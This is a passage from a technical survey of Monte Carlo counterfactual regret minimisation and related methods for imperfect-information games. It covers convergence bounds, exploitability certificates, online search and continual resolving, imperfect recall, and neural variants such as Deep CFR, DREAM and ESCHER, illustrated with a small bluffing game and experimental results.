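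These results show how loose the 2009 bound for outcome sampling is. A player who makes ten two-way decisions in a row, where every sequence of actions leads to a different information set, has 1,023 information sets, so $XA$ is 2,046. Each set forms its own group, so $M_i$ is 1,023, and the 2009 bound is proportional to $M_i^2|A|/\delta^2$, which is about 2.2 trillion. Both figures leave out a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and other constants, but those cannot account for a billionfold difference.

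In practice the differences between the newer algorithms may be small. Fiegel and colleagues compared IXOMD, Balanced OMD and their own two algorithms on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the total number of actions per player ranged from 12 to 24,570. With the learning rates from the theory, the algorithms did barely better than their worst-case bounds. With rates tuned separately for each algorithm and game, all four performed about equally well, except that Adaptive FTRL was slightly worse. A modified version of Adaptive FTRL, without tight guarantees, was slightly better than the rest on average. So IXOMD did about as well as the others on these games, even though its bound is worse by a factor of $X$. The experiments did not include Balanced CFR.

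### Certificates

A guarantee that a strategy is good after some number of episodes is of little use if that number is impractically large. The usual alternative, a best-response calculation, requires the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm found a way to bound exploitability from the episodes alone, and they call the result a certificate.

Their algorithm builds up a partial tree of the histories it has seen. It controls both players and can see the full history, so this is an easier setting than bandit feedback, but it can only play from the start and does not know the chance probabilities. The simulator supplies an upper and a lower limit on the payoffs below every unexplored history. At each chance event $h$, the algorithm uses the observed frequencies and allows for error with a margin of

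$$\rho(h) = \sqrt{\frac{|A_h|\log 2 + \log(t^2\, C_t\, n)}{2\,t_h}}$$

times the range of payoffs below $h$. Here $|A_h|$ is the number of outcomes, $t$ the number of episodes so far, $t_h$ the number that reached $h$, $C_t$ the number of chance events in the partial tree and $n$ the number of players.

This produces two versions of the game, one with every uncertain payoff as high as possible for player 1 and one with them as low as possible. The algorithm solves both. Player 1 takes the equilibrium strategy from the low version and player 2 takes the one from the high version, so each assumes the payoffs least favorable to them. With probability at least $1-2/t^2$, the exploitability of these strategies is no more than the difference between the two games' values. The players can use any strategy in the unexplored parts, because the payoff limits cover every possible outcome there.

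Once the algorithm has seen the whole tree of the bluffing game, the only uncertainty is how often chance deals High. After 1,000 episodes ρ is 0.089, so the margin is 0.36 and the certificate guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.71. This guarantee falls to 0.1 after about 79,000 episodes, less than a quarter of the 350,000 iterations that external sampling needs by the logarithmic bound. The chance of failure is also far smaller, at less than one in a billion. But the algorithm has to solve the game exactly, which is often impossible in games less trivial than this one. If the deck's probabilities are known, as in real card games, the margin disappears and the certificate is exact as soon as the tree is complete.

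Both players explore by using the strategies that would be best if all the uncertainty turned out in their favour. This leads them to parts of the tree they know little about. Unlike MCCFR, the algorithm therefore doesn't need a fixed sampling strategy that gives every play a minimum probability. For larger games, Zhang and Sandholm replace the exact solver with one iteration of CFR or MCCFR per episode. This takes much less computation, but the certified gap can fluctuate for strategies the players rarely sample, and Zhang and Sandholm could prove the usual rate only for a modified version of the certificate.

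The tests used four-card Goofspiel and Leduc poker with 13 ranks. In both games, every certificate-finding version of the algorithms gave a nontrivial certificate after fewer episodes than the game has nodes. "Nontrivial" is a low bar, since it means only that the certified exploitability was below the full range of payoffs.

Zhang and Sandholm also prove that no certificate whose chance of failure falls like a power of $1/t$ can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. Suppose a player chooses between a machine that always pays 1/2 and one that pays 1 with an unknown probability, which is above or below 1/2 by about $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. After $t$ trials, any method still picks the wrong machine with a probability of about a power of $1/t$, so a smaller certificate would be wrong too often. Their algorithm with the exact solver achieves this rate, so the extra logarithm is unavoidable if the certificate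 is to become more reliable in this way as the run goes on.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to a player with even less feedback, who learns only the total loss of the strategy they chose and not which information sets they reached. They represent each complete strategy as a path through a graph and add shortcuts so that no path is long. For a game with $|Z|$ terminal nodes and $N$ pure strategies for the player, regret after $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{|Z|\,T\log N}$ with high probability, even against an opponent who adapts.

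The best earlier regret guarantee for an efficient algorithm was $|Z|^2\sqrt T$. The new guarantee reduces the number of rounds needed from $|Z|^4/\varepsilon^2$ to $|Z|\log N/\varepsilon^2$. Since $\log N$ can be nearly as large as $|Z|$, this number can still grow with the square of the game's size. Seeing one's own information sets therefore greatly reduces the number of rounds needed.

Another approach is to prove better bounds for easy games. *Tsallis-INF* is an existing algorithm for choosing among actions with bandit feedback, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that it learns faster when the gaps between good and bad actions are larger. This could explain some of the difference between worst-case bounds and actual runs. But the paper covers only games where each player moves once and leaves sequential games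 as an open problem.

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that CFR with a suitable local learning rule reaches an exploitability of order $1/T$ after $T$ exact iterations, so halving the error takes only twice as many iterations. Players who have to learn the game from episodes cannot achieve this rate because of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound. Full walks therefore become more attractive relative to learning from episodes as the target error gets smaller, provided the tree is small enough to walk at all.

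The episode counts so far are for average strategies. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, study how fast the current strategies can converge. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and gradually weakens the penalty over time. With high probability, the exploitability of the current strategies is of order $t^{-1/4}$ after every episode $t$, up to logarithmic factors, in both matrix and sequential games.

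An earlier lower bound shows that $t^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate if the players do not know the game and cannot tell each other their actions. Reaching an error of ε then takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the average. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100 million episodes instead of 10,000. Each update must also change the strategy across the whole tree, and Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could update only the path it played.

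## Sampling while a game is being played

The methods described so far sample the whole game and store a strategy for every information set before play begins. A program given an unfamiliar game, or one too large to store, has to work out its moves during play, often with a second or less for each. It should spend most of that time on its current situation.

A chess program can choose a move by searching forward from the current position, but when information is hidden, a program cannot solve a position in isolation. Suppose player 1 in the bluffing game has bet and player 2 must reply. The right reply depends on how often player 1 would have bet with the other card. Player 2 does better by calling if player 1 bluffs more than a third of the time with a Low card, and by folding if player 1 bluffs less often.

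A program that solves only this position can choose a bad strategy even if it knows the right bluffing rate. In equilibrium, player 1 holds High in three of every four bets, so calling and folding both average −1 for player 2. The program would therefore rate every calling probability as equally good, including zero. But if player 2 always folds, player 1 can win 1 per game instead of 1/3.

The calling rate of 2/3 depends on the payoff for checking with Low, even though player 1 can no longer check after betting. If that check lost 1/2 instead of 1, player 2 should call only half the time, because $1-3c = -1/2$ at $c = 1/2$. Player 1 would still hold High in three out of four bets. *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) demonstrates this problem, known as non-locality, on a similar game.

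### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which has been very successful in Go, simulates many plays from the current position. For each action $a$ it stores the number of visits $n_a$ and the average payoff $v_a$. A common selection rule, UCT, takes the action with the highest value of

$$v_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the decision and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. The square root is large for actions with few visits, so the search keeps returning to them. In games with hidden information, the program keeps these statistics for information sets and can use the visit frequencies as its strategy.

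The averages contain no counterfactual weights, which avoids the noise from large importance weights, but they depend on where the simulations start. The version that Lisý and colleagues tested starts equally often from every history in the current information set. When player 2 faces a bet, it would start from High and Low equally often, so it would always call. If it started from High three times in four, the correct proportion, the two actions would tie and it would call about half the time, and player 1 could then earn 1/2 by betting every hand.

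In games where the players move simultaneously but otherwise see everything, each position can be solved on its own, so non-locality does not arise. Kovařík and Lisý (2017) proved in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that tree search in these games need not converge to equilibrium if each player uses a separate no-regret rule at every position and learns from the raw payoffs. They constructed a no-regret rule that leads the search to a result far from equilibrium. The payoff after a pair of moves depends on the strategies further down the tree, which are still changing. If those changes coincide with the choices higher up, the observed payoffs are a biased sample.

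They also proved that if the search passes up the average payoff from a position so far, instead of the latest payoff, it converges with any no-regret rule that keeps exploring. They proved that ordinary tree search converges if the rule also has a property they call unbiased payoff observations. In their experiments, regret matching and Exp3, a standard rule for learning from bandit feedback, appeared to have this property, but they did not prove it. Ordinary tree search generally came as close to equilibrium as the averaged version, and did so faster.

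*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) compared tree search with MCCFR in poker. In Kuhn poker, MCCFR came very close to equilibrium, while tree search settled slightly away from it and still sometimes chose actions that are never worth playing. The second test used full two-player limit Texas hold'em, with the cards sorted into ten groups by strength. To save memory, the players forgot their earlier groups, so MCCFR lost its convergence guarantee. Against a fixed strategy that MCCFR had computed earlier, tree search quickly reached a reasonable level and then stopped improving, while MCCFR learned more slowly but kept getting better.

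Results against a near-equilibrium opponent say little about exploitability. In the bluffing game, a player 2 who always calls does as well against player 1's equilibrium strategy as one who calls two times in three. Ponsen and colleagues also played 10,000 hands against each of two existing poker programs. The table gives average winnings in small bets per hand, with a standard deviation of about 0.06:

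| Method | Against PokI | Against Sparbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 10 card groups | 0.077 | −0.103 |
| MCCFR, 10 card groups | 0.059 | −0.091 |
| MCCFR, 100 card groups | 0.191 | 0.046 |

With ten groups there was no significant difference between the methods. Using 100 groups made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm.

### Online outcome sampling

Lisý and colleagues adapted outcome sampling for use during a match. Their method, online outcome sampling, starts every sample at the beginning of the game, even when the match is well under way. Each sample adds at most one information set to the tree and plays randomly from there to the end.

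For each sample, with a fixed probability called the targeting rate, the algorithm targets the current situation by drawing only actions that are consistent with the match so far. Otherwise it samples as usual. It can target either the player's current information set or all histories with the same publicly visible actions. The second option is less focused, but it doesn't use one player's private information to decide where to search.

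Importance weights correct for the targeting. Suppose player 2 faces a bet, both players' current strategies choose each action with equal probability, and the targeting rate is 0.9. Plays that include a bet make up 95% of the samples instead of 50%, so their weight is divided by 1.9. Low–check comes up one time in 40 instead of one in four, so its weight is multiplied by ten. The algorithm uses these rare samples to estimate what player 1 gives up by bluffing.

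With a targeting rate of 1, the algorithm would never sample a check, so its estimated value for checking would always be zero. Player 1 would then appear indifferent about bluffing when $1-3c = 0$, so player 2 would learn to call one time in three instead of two in three. Player 1 could then earn 2/3, twice the value of the game, by betting every hand.

The weights need a further correction as the match progresses. Suppose 1,000 of the first million samples reached an information set, each with a weight of 1,000. When the match reaches that set, targeting sends half of the next million samples to it, each with a weight of 2. The 1,000 early samples, which came from poorer strategies, would count as much in total as the 500,000 later ones. Online outcome sampling therefore multiplies the later updates by 500, so that all samples have a similar weight at the current information set.

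Lisý and colleagues show that, for any chosen ε, the computed strategy is an ε-equilibrium with high probability after enough samples. The targeting rate must be below 1 and the algorithm must keep exploring, so that every play has a positive probability of being sampled and the usual MCCFR theorem applies.

Online outcome sampling was compared with tree search on small versions of three games, with 0.1 to 1.6 seconds per move. In Goofspiel, tree search became more exploitable with more time, and online outcome sampling was substantially less exploitable at every setting. In Liar's Dice, tree search barely improved after 0.4 seconds, while online outcome sampling kept improving except when the targeting rate was 1. In poker, tree search was less exploitable than online outcome sampling at all these time limits.

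Low exploitability also did not guarantee wins. In 13-card Goofspiel with one second per move, online outcome sampling won only about 30% of its matches against UCT. The game has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ terminal histories, so one second was far too little time to get near an equilibrium.

### Monte Carlo continual resolving

Starting every sample at the beginning of the game uses time and memory on parts of the tree that the match can no longer reach. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) avoids this by starting samples from the current public state, the set of histories consistent with what both players have seen. After a bet in the bluffing game, this state contains the histories High–bet and Low–bet.

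To deal with non-locality, they add an artificial choice at the start of this subgame. At each information set there, the opponent can either continue or stop and take a fixed payoff, equal to what the opponent would have earned against the player's previously computed strategy. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) uses the same construction, called a resolving game.

Suppose player 2 has already computed the equilibrium calling rate of 2/3 and solves again after player 1 bets. In the new solve, player 1 holds High or Low with equal probability and can stop for 5/3 with High or −1 with Low, the average payoffs for betting against that calling rate. If player 1 continues, the bet earns $1+c$ with High and $1-3c$ with Low, where $c$ is player 2's new calling rate. Player 1 gains by continuing with High if $c$ is above 2/3, and with Low if $c$ is below 2/3. The best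 calling rate is therefore 2/3 again, and the algorithm finds it without sampling any checks.

With this construction, the new strategy cannot be worse than the old one, but it may not be better. If the old strategy called 92% of the time, the same calculation would give 92% again.

Monte Carlo continual resolving runs outcome sampling on the full game before the match, then on a new resolving game whenever play reaches a public state it has not yet solved. Each run also provides the opponent's values for the next resolving game. After $T_0$ iterations before the match and $T_R$ for each of $N$ later solves, with probability at least $(1-p)^{N+1}$,

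$$\text{expl}_i(\sigma) \;\le\; K\left(\frac{2N-1}{\sqrt{T_R}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{T_0}}\right), \qquad K = \left(1+\sqrt{2/p}\right)\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\delta}$$

Here $\text{expl}_i$ is how far player $i$'s payoff can fall below the game's value, and $\delta$ is the lowest probability of sampling any play. Each solve can add two errors, one in its strategy and one in the values it passes on. The last solve passes on no values, so there are at most $2N-1$ errors. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$ in computation time if all the iteration counts grow in proportion. The proof treats every subgame as if it were as large as the full game. In games whose subgames shrink quickly, a small constant could replace $N$.

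The theorem assumes the usual conditions for outcome sampling and that each run produces the exact counterfactual values of its average strategy. Computing these values would require walking through the whole remaining tree, so the implementation estimates them from samples, and the theorem does not cover the resulting error. In a test on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, simple averages of the sampled values eventually drifted away from the correct values, while averages weighted by reach probability converged. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý therefore used the weighted averages.

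The table shows the method's results in larger games, with five seconds of computation before each match and one second per move. The numbers are average winnings as a percentage of the maximum payoff, and their margins of error are up to about six points. This version discarded its earlier regrets before each new solve.

| Game | Against MCCFR | Against online outcome sampling, information-set targeting | Against online outcome sampling, public targeting | Against tree search with UCT |
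|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 24.4 | 4.9 | – | −56.0 |
| Liar's Dice, two dice each | 37.8 | −31.2 | 44.2 | −44.8 |
| Simplified poker | 9.5 | −3.5 | 11.9 | −2.5 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −6.2 | −14.6 | −9.8 | −14.3 |

Tree search won in all four games, although it has no convergence guarantee. These results don't show which method is less exploitable, since a strategy close to equilibrium protects against losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In small games, where exploitability could be computed, continual resolving was less exploitable than MCCFR in Liar's Dice and more exploitable in Goofspiel. Its value estimates settled quickly in Liar's Dice and slowly in larger versions of Goofspiel.

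In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks. The only public information is the number of moves, so the subgame includes every position at that stage of the game. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use smaller subgames that contain only the histories consistent with one player's own information. The resolving game's guarantee holds in these subgames only with additional constraints.

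### Sound online play

A program that computes its moves during play may never produce a complete strategy, so its exploitability is not always well defined. In *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) instead evaluate a program over a series of matches. They call it ε-sound if its expected average payoff, against any opponent and over any number of matches, is at least as high as that of a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy.

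A player can choose every move from some equilibrium and still be unsound. In one example, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then sends player 2 to room A or room B, where player 2 also chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2's strategy is in equilibrium whenever the probabilities of heads in the two rooms average 1/2. One such strategy is to always choose heads in A and tails in B, and another is to flip a fair coin in both rooms. But following the first strategy in A and the second in B makes player 2 choose heads three quarters of the time, so player 1 can win an average of 1/2 by always choosing heads.

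Online outcome sampling can make this mistake because the samples it targets depend on which room the match has reached. Each run can approach an equilibrium, as the algorithm's theorem guarantees, but runs for different rooms may approach different ones. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues simulated this with separate runs for the two rooms. After a million iterations, each run's strategy had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy that combined moves from both runs had an exploitability of 0.17. They had chosen the starting regrets to push the runs towards different equilibria, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how large it usually is.

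They distinguish three levels of consistency:

- Local consistency means that each move agrees with some ε-equilibrium. It does not guarantee soundness.
- Global consistency means that all the moves in a series of matches agree with the same ε-equilibrium. The average loss beyond ε then shrinks towards zero as the number of matches grows, but early matches can go badly.
- Strong global consistency means that the program follows one ε-equilibrium fixed before play begins. This guarantees ε-soundness from the first match.

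A program for the two-room game shows why the second level is not enough. The program plays heads in whichever room it visits first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices in every later match. Its moves are always consistent with an equilibrium, but an opponent who knows the program can win the first match by choosing heads.

Šustr, Schmid and colleagues classify continual resolving as strongly globally consistent because the stored values tie each new solution to the earlier strategy. Suppose the computation before the match gave probabilities of heads of 0.7 in room A and 0.3 in room B. In room A, player 1 can stop for 0.4 after choosing heads or −0.4 after choosing tails. Any probability other than 0.7 would let player 1 gain by continuing with one of these choices. The same reasoning gives 0.3 in room B, so the two answers average 1/2 even though the program solves only the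 room it reaches. When the values are sampled, errors in the stopping payoffs can move this average away from 1/2.

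## More players, imperfect memory and neural networks

The convergence theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which the players forget nothing and the algorithm stores exact totals for every information set. It therefore does not cover six-player poker. Full-size hold'em is too large for exact storage, so programs either merge information sets or replace the tables of totals with neural networks.

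### More than two players

Regret matching keeps a player's regret low whatever the others do, so each player's overall regret stays low with any number of players and any payoffs. If every player has low regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of strategies, one for each player. No player can gain more than a small ε on average by committing to some other strategy before the draw:

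$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu}\left[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu}\left[u_i(\sigma)\right]+\varepsilon \qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and strategy } \sigma_i'$$

Sampling from $\mu$ after $T$ rounds means picking one of those rounds at random and using every player's strategy from that round. The most that player $i$ could gain by switching equals player $i$'s average regret.

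Such a distribution need not contain a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each wins 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If they alternate in step between A and B, each averages 1.5. Always choosing A would have earned 1 and always choosing B would have earned 1/2, so neither player has any regret. But each player's average strategy is a coin flip, and if they flip independently, each averages only 3/4. Either player could earn 1 by always choosing A instead, so the pair of average strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

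Adding a third player who makes no decisions and pays the others' winnings would make this game zero-sum, but the average strategies would still fail in the same way. They fail because the first two players' choices were coordinated, and averaging each player's strategy separately loses that coordination. In a two-player zero-sum game this loss is harmless, because the players' actual earnings cancel when their regrets are added.

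This failure can occur when regret is low, but it is not inevitable. If both players start with coin flips and use regret matching with exact values, they choose A from the second round on, and their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

Bai and colleagues prove a sampled version of the result for $m$ players. If all of them run Balanced OMD, a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^3\,\max_i X_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

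is enough to find an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with high probability, ignoring logarithms. Here $X_i$ and $A_i$ are player $i$'s numbers of information sets and actions. Balanced CFR needs about $mH$ times as many episodes. Both guarantees apply when all players copy their strategies from the same randomly chosen round, which requires a shared random signal. A poker program playing against strangers has no such signal.

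### Blueprints for poker

Pluribus nevertheless beat professional players at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Before the match, sampled CFR had computed a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, Pluribus searched for improvements to the blueprint. Libratus had earlier used a similar combination to beat professionals at the two-player game. According to *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022), every superhuman poker program has used an advanced variant of CFR.

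Pluribus's wins show that sampled self-play combined with search can produce very strong play in six-player poker. They do not show that its strategy was close to a Nash equilibrium, or how much it could lose to players who cooperated or had studied its weaknesses. They also do not show how much the blueprint and the search each contributed.

Even an exact equilibrium would offer less protection with six players than with two. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. In the A-or-B game, "both choose A" and "both choose B" are equilibria, but if one player follows the first and the other follows the second, each wins nothing.

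### Players who forget

Poker programs save memory by merging information sets, so one stored strategy covers several situations. Some merges make a player forget something they once knew, so the game no longer has perfect recall.

Suppose that after a call in the bluffing game, player 1 may raise the stake by 1, which player 2 must accept, but player 1 has forgotten the card by then. Raising gains 1 with High and loses 1 with Low. Counterfactual values leave out player 1's own action probabilities, so the two cards always have equal weight. The regrets for raising therefore cancel on every round, and exact CFR always raises half the time.

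The other probabilities adjust in response until, on average, player 1 bluffs with probability 3/7, player 2 calls with probability 4/7, and player 1 earns 3/7 per game. But against this calling strategy, player 1 could earn 4/7 by betting only with High and always raising. Player 1's average regret therefore stays near 1/7, even though the regret at the forgetful decision is zero in every round.

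That zero is the sum of +1/7 for raising with High and −1/7 for raising with Low. A strategy that checks every Low card reaches the decision only with High, so it gets the gain without the loss. With perfect recall, a player's own earlier choices multiply the probability of every history in an information set by the same factor, so no strategy can keep the gain and avoid the loss in this way.

Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, identify a class of games where forgetting is harmless. They call a game well-formed if the plays that pass through any two merged information sets can be paired so that:

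- the payoffs of paired plays are proportional
- their chance probabilities are proportional
- the opponents cannot tell paired plays apart
- the player sees and does the same things in both plays from the merged decision onward

The regrets at the merged sets are then also proportional, so a gain at one cannot offset a loss at another. The altered bluffing game fails the first condition because raising wins with one card and loses with the other. Lanctot and colleagues also construct a game that fails only the third condition, and player 1's average regret never approaches zero in that game either.

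Die-roll poker is an example of a well-formed game. Each player rolls a private die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, players can safely forget the first roll and remember only the total, because a 1 followed by a 5 is worth the same as a 4 followed by a 2.

If the payoffs are only roughly proportional, with an error of at most $\delta_I$ at merged set $I$, Lanctot and colleagues prove that average regret in the full game is at most

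$$\frac{\Delta K\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}+\sum_I n_I\,\delta_I$$

where $n_I$ is the number of original information sets merged into $I$. The constant $K$ depends on the proportions, and equals the number of merged sets if paired plays have identical payoffs and chance probabilities. The second term does not shrink with more iterations. In a well-formed game it is zero.

They tested several kinds of forgetting with chance sampling and measured regret in the original games:

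| Game | What players forget | Memory saved | Well-formed | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll poker | The first roll, once they know the total | 67% | Yes | None |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | The order of failed moves within a turn | 20% | Yes | None |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | The order of successful moves | 87% | No | Small increase; no longer approaches zero |
| Bluff, two dice each | All but the last eight bids | 85% | No | Very small increase after millions of iterations |

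Forgetting can therefore be a good bargain even without a guarantee, although nothing in the theory predicts which details are safe to forget.

### Equilibria of simplified games

Merging information sets can cause problems even when the game still has perfect recall. For example, a program might simplify the bluffing game by merging High and Low, so that player 1 never sees the card. Player 1 still acts only once, so the simplified game has perfect recall and CFR converges to one of its equilibria. In every equilibrium, player 2 always calls, and player 1 may bet with any probability because betting and checking then both give player 1 an average payoff of 0.

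In the simplified game, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always calling. In the full game, player 1 can see the card and earns 1/2 against that strategy by betting only with High. The equilibrium of the simplified game therefore has an exploitability of 1/2 in the full game, the same as that of two players who flip coins. More iterations would only bring the program closer to this equilibrium.

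An equilibrium of a simplified game protects a player only against opponents who are limited to the same simplification, and real opponents can use the distinctions it removed. Lanctot and colleagues cite earlier counterexamples showing that simplification in general gives no guarantee for the full game. Their own bounds do give one, because they apply to regret in the original game.

### Deep CFR

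*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* proposes a neural network instead of hand-made groups. The network takes a description of an information set, such as the cards and the bets so far, and predicts the regret of each action. It can make predictions for information sets that no sample has reached. Deep CFR, the paper's algorithm, repeats these steps for each player:

1. Make $K$ walks of the tree with external sampling. At each decision, apply regret matching to the acting player's network output to get the current strategy.
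2. At the updating player's information sets, store the sampled regrets in that player's memory. At the opponent's, store the opponent's current strategy in another memory.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights to predict the stored regrets from all iterations so far, minimizing the squared error.
4. Use the new network as the source of the player's next strategy.

After the last iteration, the algorithm trains another network on the stored strategies to approximate the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* avoids this step by keeping the regret networks from all iterations and picking one at random to play each game.

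The regret network learns averages instead of totals, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean. Regret matching gives the same strategy with either, because it uses only the ratios between actions, and the mean for each action at an information set is its total divided by the same number of stored samples. In the first iteration on the bluffing game, about half of player 2's stored regrets for calling are −0.5, from High–bet, and the rest are +1.5, from Low–bet. Their mean is 0.5, twice the exact regret of 1/4, because only half the walks reach the decision. The mean for folding is −0.5, so under regret matching player 2 still always calls.

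*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* tests Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has more than a billion information sets, and the network has 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached a total exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an earlier method that trains networks to respond to opponents' past play. Deep CFR also matched a table-based solution that sorted the game's decisions into 3.6 million groups. It visited fewer nodes than that solution, but training the networks took considerable extra time.

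In full two-player limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game. It beat a table-based strategy with 3.3 million groups by 6, but lost by 6 to one with 33 million groups and by 11 to one with 330 million.

Deep CFR trains its network from scratch each time, and final exploitability was about 50% higher when it kept training one network instead. When no predicted regret is positive, Deep CFR plays the action with the highest predicted regret. Final exploitability was also about 50% higher with the usual rule, which is to play uniformly in that case. When a memory fills up, the algorithm keeps a random selection of all the samples collected so far. A version that kept only the newest samples began to get worse once its memory was full.

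### The error that remains

For $K$ walks per iteration, the paper's bound on average regret, with probability at least $1-p$, is

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{pK}}\right)\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}\;+\;4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$$

The first term resembles the external-sampling bound but has $|\mathcal I_i|$ in place of $M_i$, which avoids the mistake at the end of the 2009 proof. The second term comes from the network. $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ bounds how far the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve on the stored samples. This term does not depend on $T$, so more iterations do not remove it.

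The second term as printed cannot be right. If all payoffs were 100 times smaller, regret would also be 100 times smaller. But Δ would fall by a factor of 100 and the squared error by a factor of 10,000, so the printed term would fall by a factor of 1,000. Simply measuring payoffs in larger units would then improve the guarantee relative to the payoffs. The proof uses a squared error where it needs the error itself. Apart from constants, the correct term has $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ where the printed one has $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$.

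With the correction, the same guarantee requires a much smaller error. In the bluffing game, the two players' terms as printed add up to $33.9\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$, which is 0.1 when the excess squared error is about 0.000009. With the same constants, the corrected terms fall to 0.1 only when the excess squared error is below one ten-billionth. Both versions of the bound explain why a floor exists but are far too loose to predict its height.

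The experiments are consistent with this. With fewer walks per iteration, Deep CFR converged more slowly but reached the same final exploitability. Training each network for fewer steps did not change the speed but raised the final exploitability.

The theorem also assumes that the memories never fill up, and it does not cover the heavier weighting of later iterations used in the experiments. It bounds the regret of the current strategies, so any error in the final average-strategy network is additional.

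### Learned baselines in DREAM

*DREAM* (2020) replaces Deep CFR's external sampling with outcome sampling, which needs only complete plays. To reduce noise, it trains a network to predict the value of each action at each full history and uses the predictions as baselines. In the paper's tests, the method performed poorly without baselines.

Baselines reduce the noise from what happens after an information set, but they do not remove the importance weight for reaching it. That weight grows with each of the updating player's earlier decisions, so the network has to fit both ordinary values at early decisions and occasional huge values at late ones.

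### Removing the importance weights

ESCHER, the algorithm of McAleer and colleagues, uses the value network differently. When a sampled play passes through history $h$ in information set $I$, the estimated regret of each action is

$$\hat r(I,a)=\hat q(h,a)-\sum_b\sigma_i(I,b)\,\hat q(h,b)$$

where $\hat q(h,a)$ is the network's estimate of the action's value at that history. The actual payoff of the play does not appear, and the algorithm divides by nothing.

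The opponent's actions still come from the opponent's current strategy. The updating player's actions are sampled from a strategy that stays fixed during the run and gives every action a positive probability. If the values are exact, the regret estimate averages $w(I)\,r(I,a)$, where $r(I,a)$ is the true regret and $w(I)$ is the probability that the fixed strategy plays the actions leading to $I$. The estimate is therefore too small, but by the same factor for every action at $I$ and on every round. Scaling all the regrets at $I$ by the same positive factor doesn't change the strategy that regret matching produces, so the bias does no harm. If the sampling strategy changed during the run, some rounds would count more than others.

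With exact values, McAleer and colleagues prove that total regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$ with high probability. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest $w(I)$, so rarely sampled information sets still slow learning. In theory a balanced sampling strategy is best, but the experiments used uniform sampling.

They compared the variance of the regret estimates over the first five iterations:

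| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with baselines instead of direct values | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.26 | 41 | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 530 million |

These ratios exaggerate the gain in information. If the information set behind ten coin-flip decisions in the earlier example has a true regret of 1, the weighted estimate is 1,024 on one walk in 1,024 and 0 otherwise, while ESCHER's is 1 on that same walk and 0 otherwise. The variance falls by a factor of about a million, but the weighted estimate is always 1,024 times ESCHER's, so with regret tables both would produce the same strategies. Dropping the weight helps because a neural network learns more easily from targets of similar size. The variances in the table also cover all the regrets estimated in an iteration, so they include real differences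 between information sets as well as sampling noise.

The match results are better evidence. ESCHER performed about as well as DREAM and NFSP in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and beat both in 5×5 Dark Hex. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won more than 90% of its games against each of them. DREAM and NFSP did no better in dark chess than a random player. These games were too large for McAleer and colleagues to compute exploitability.

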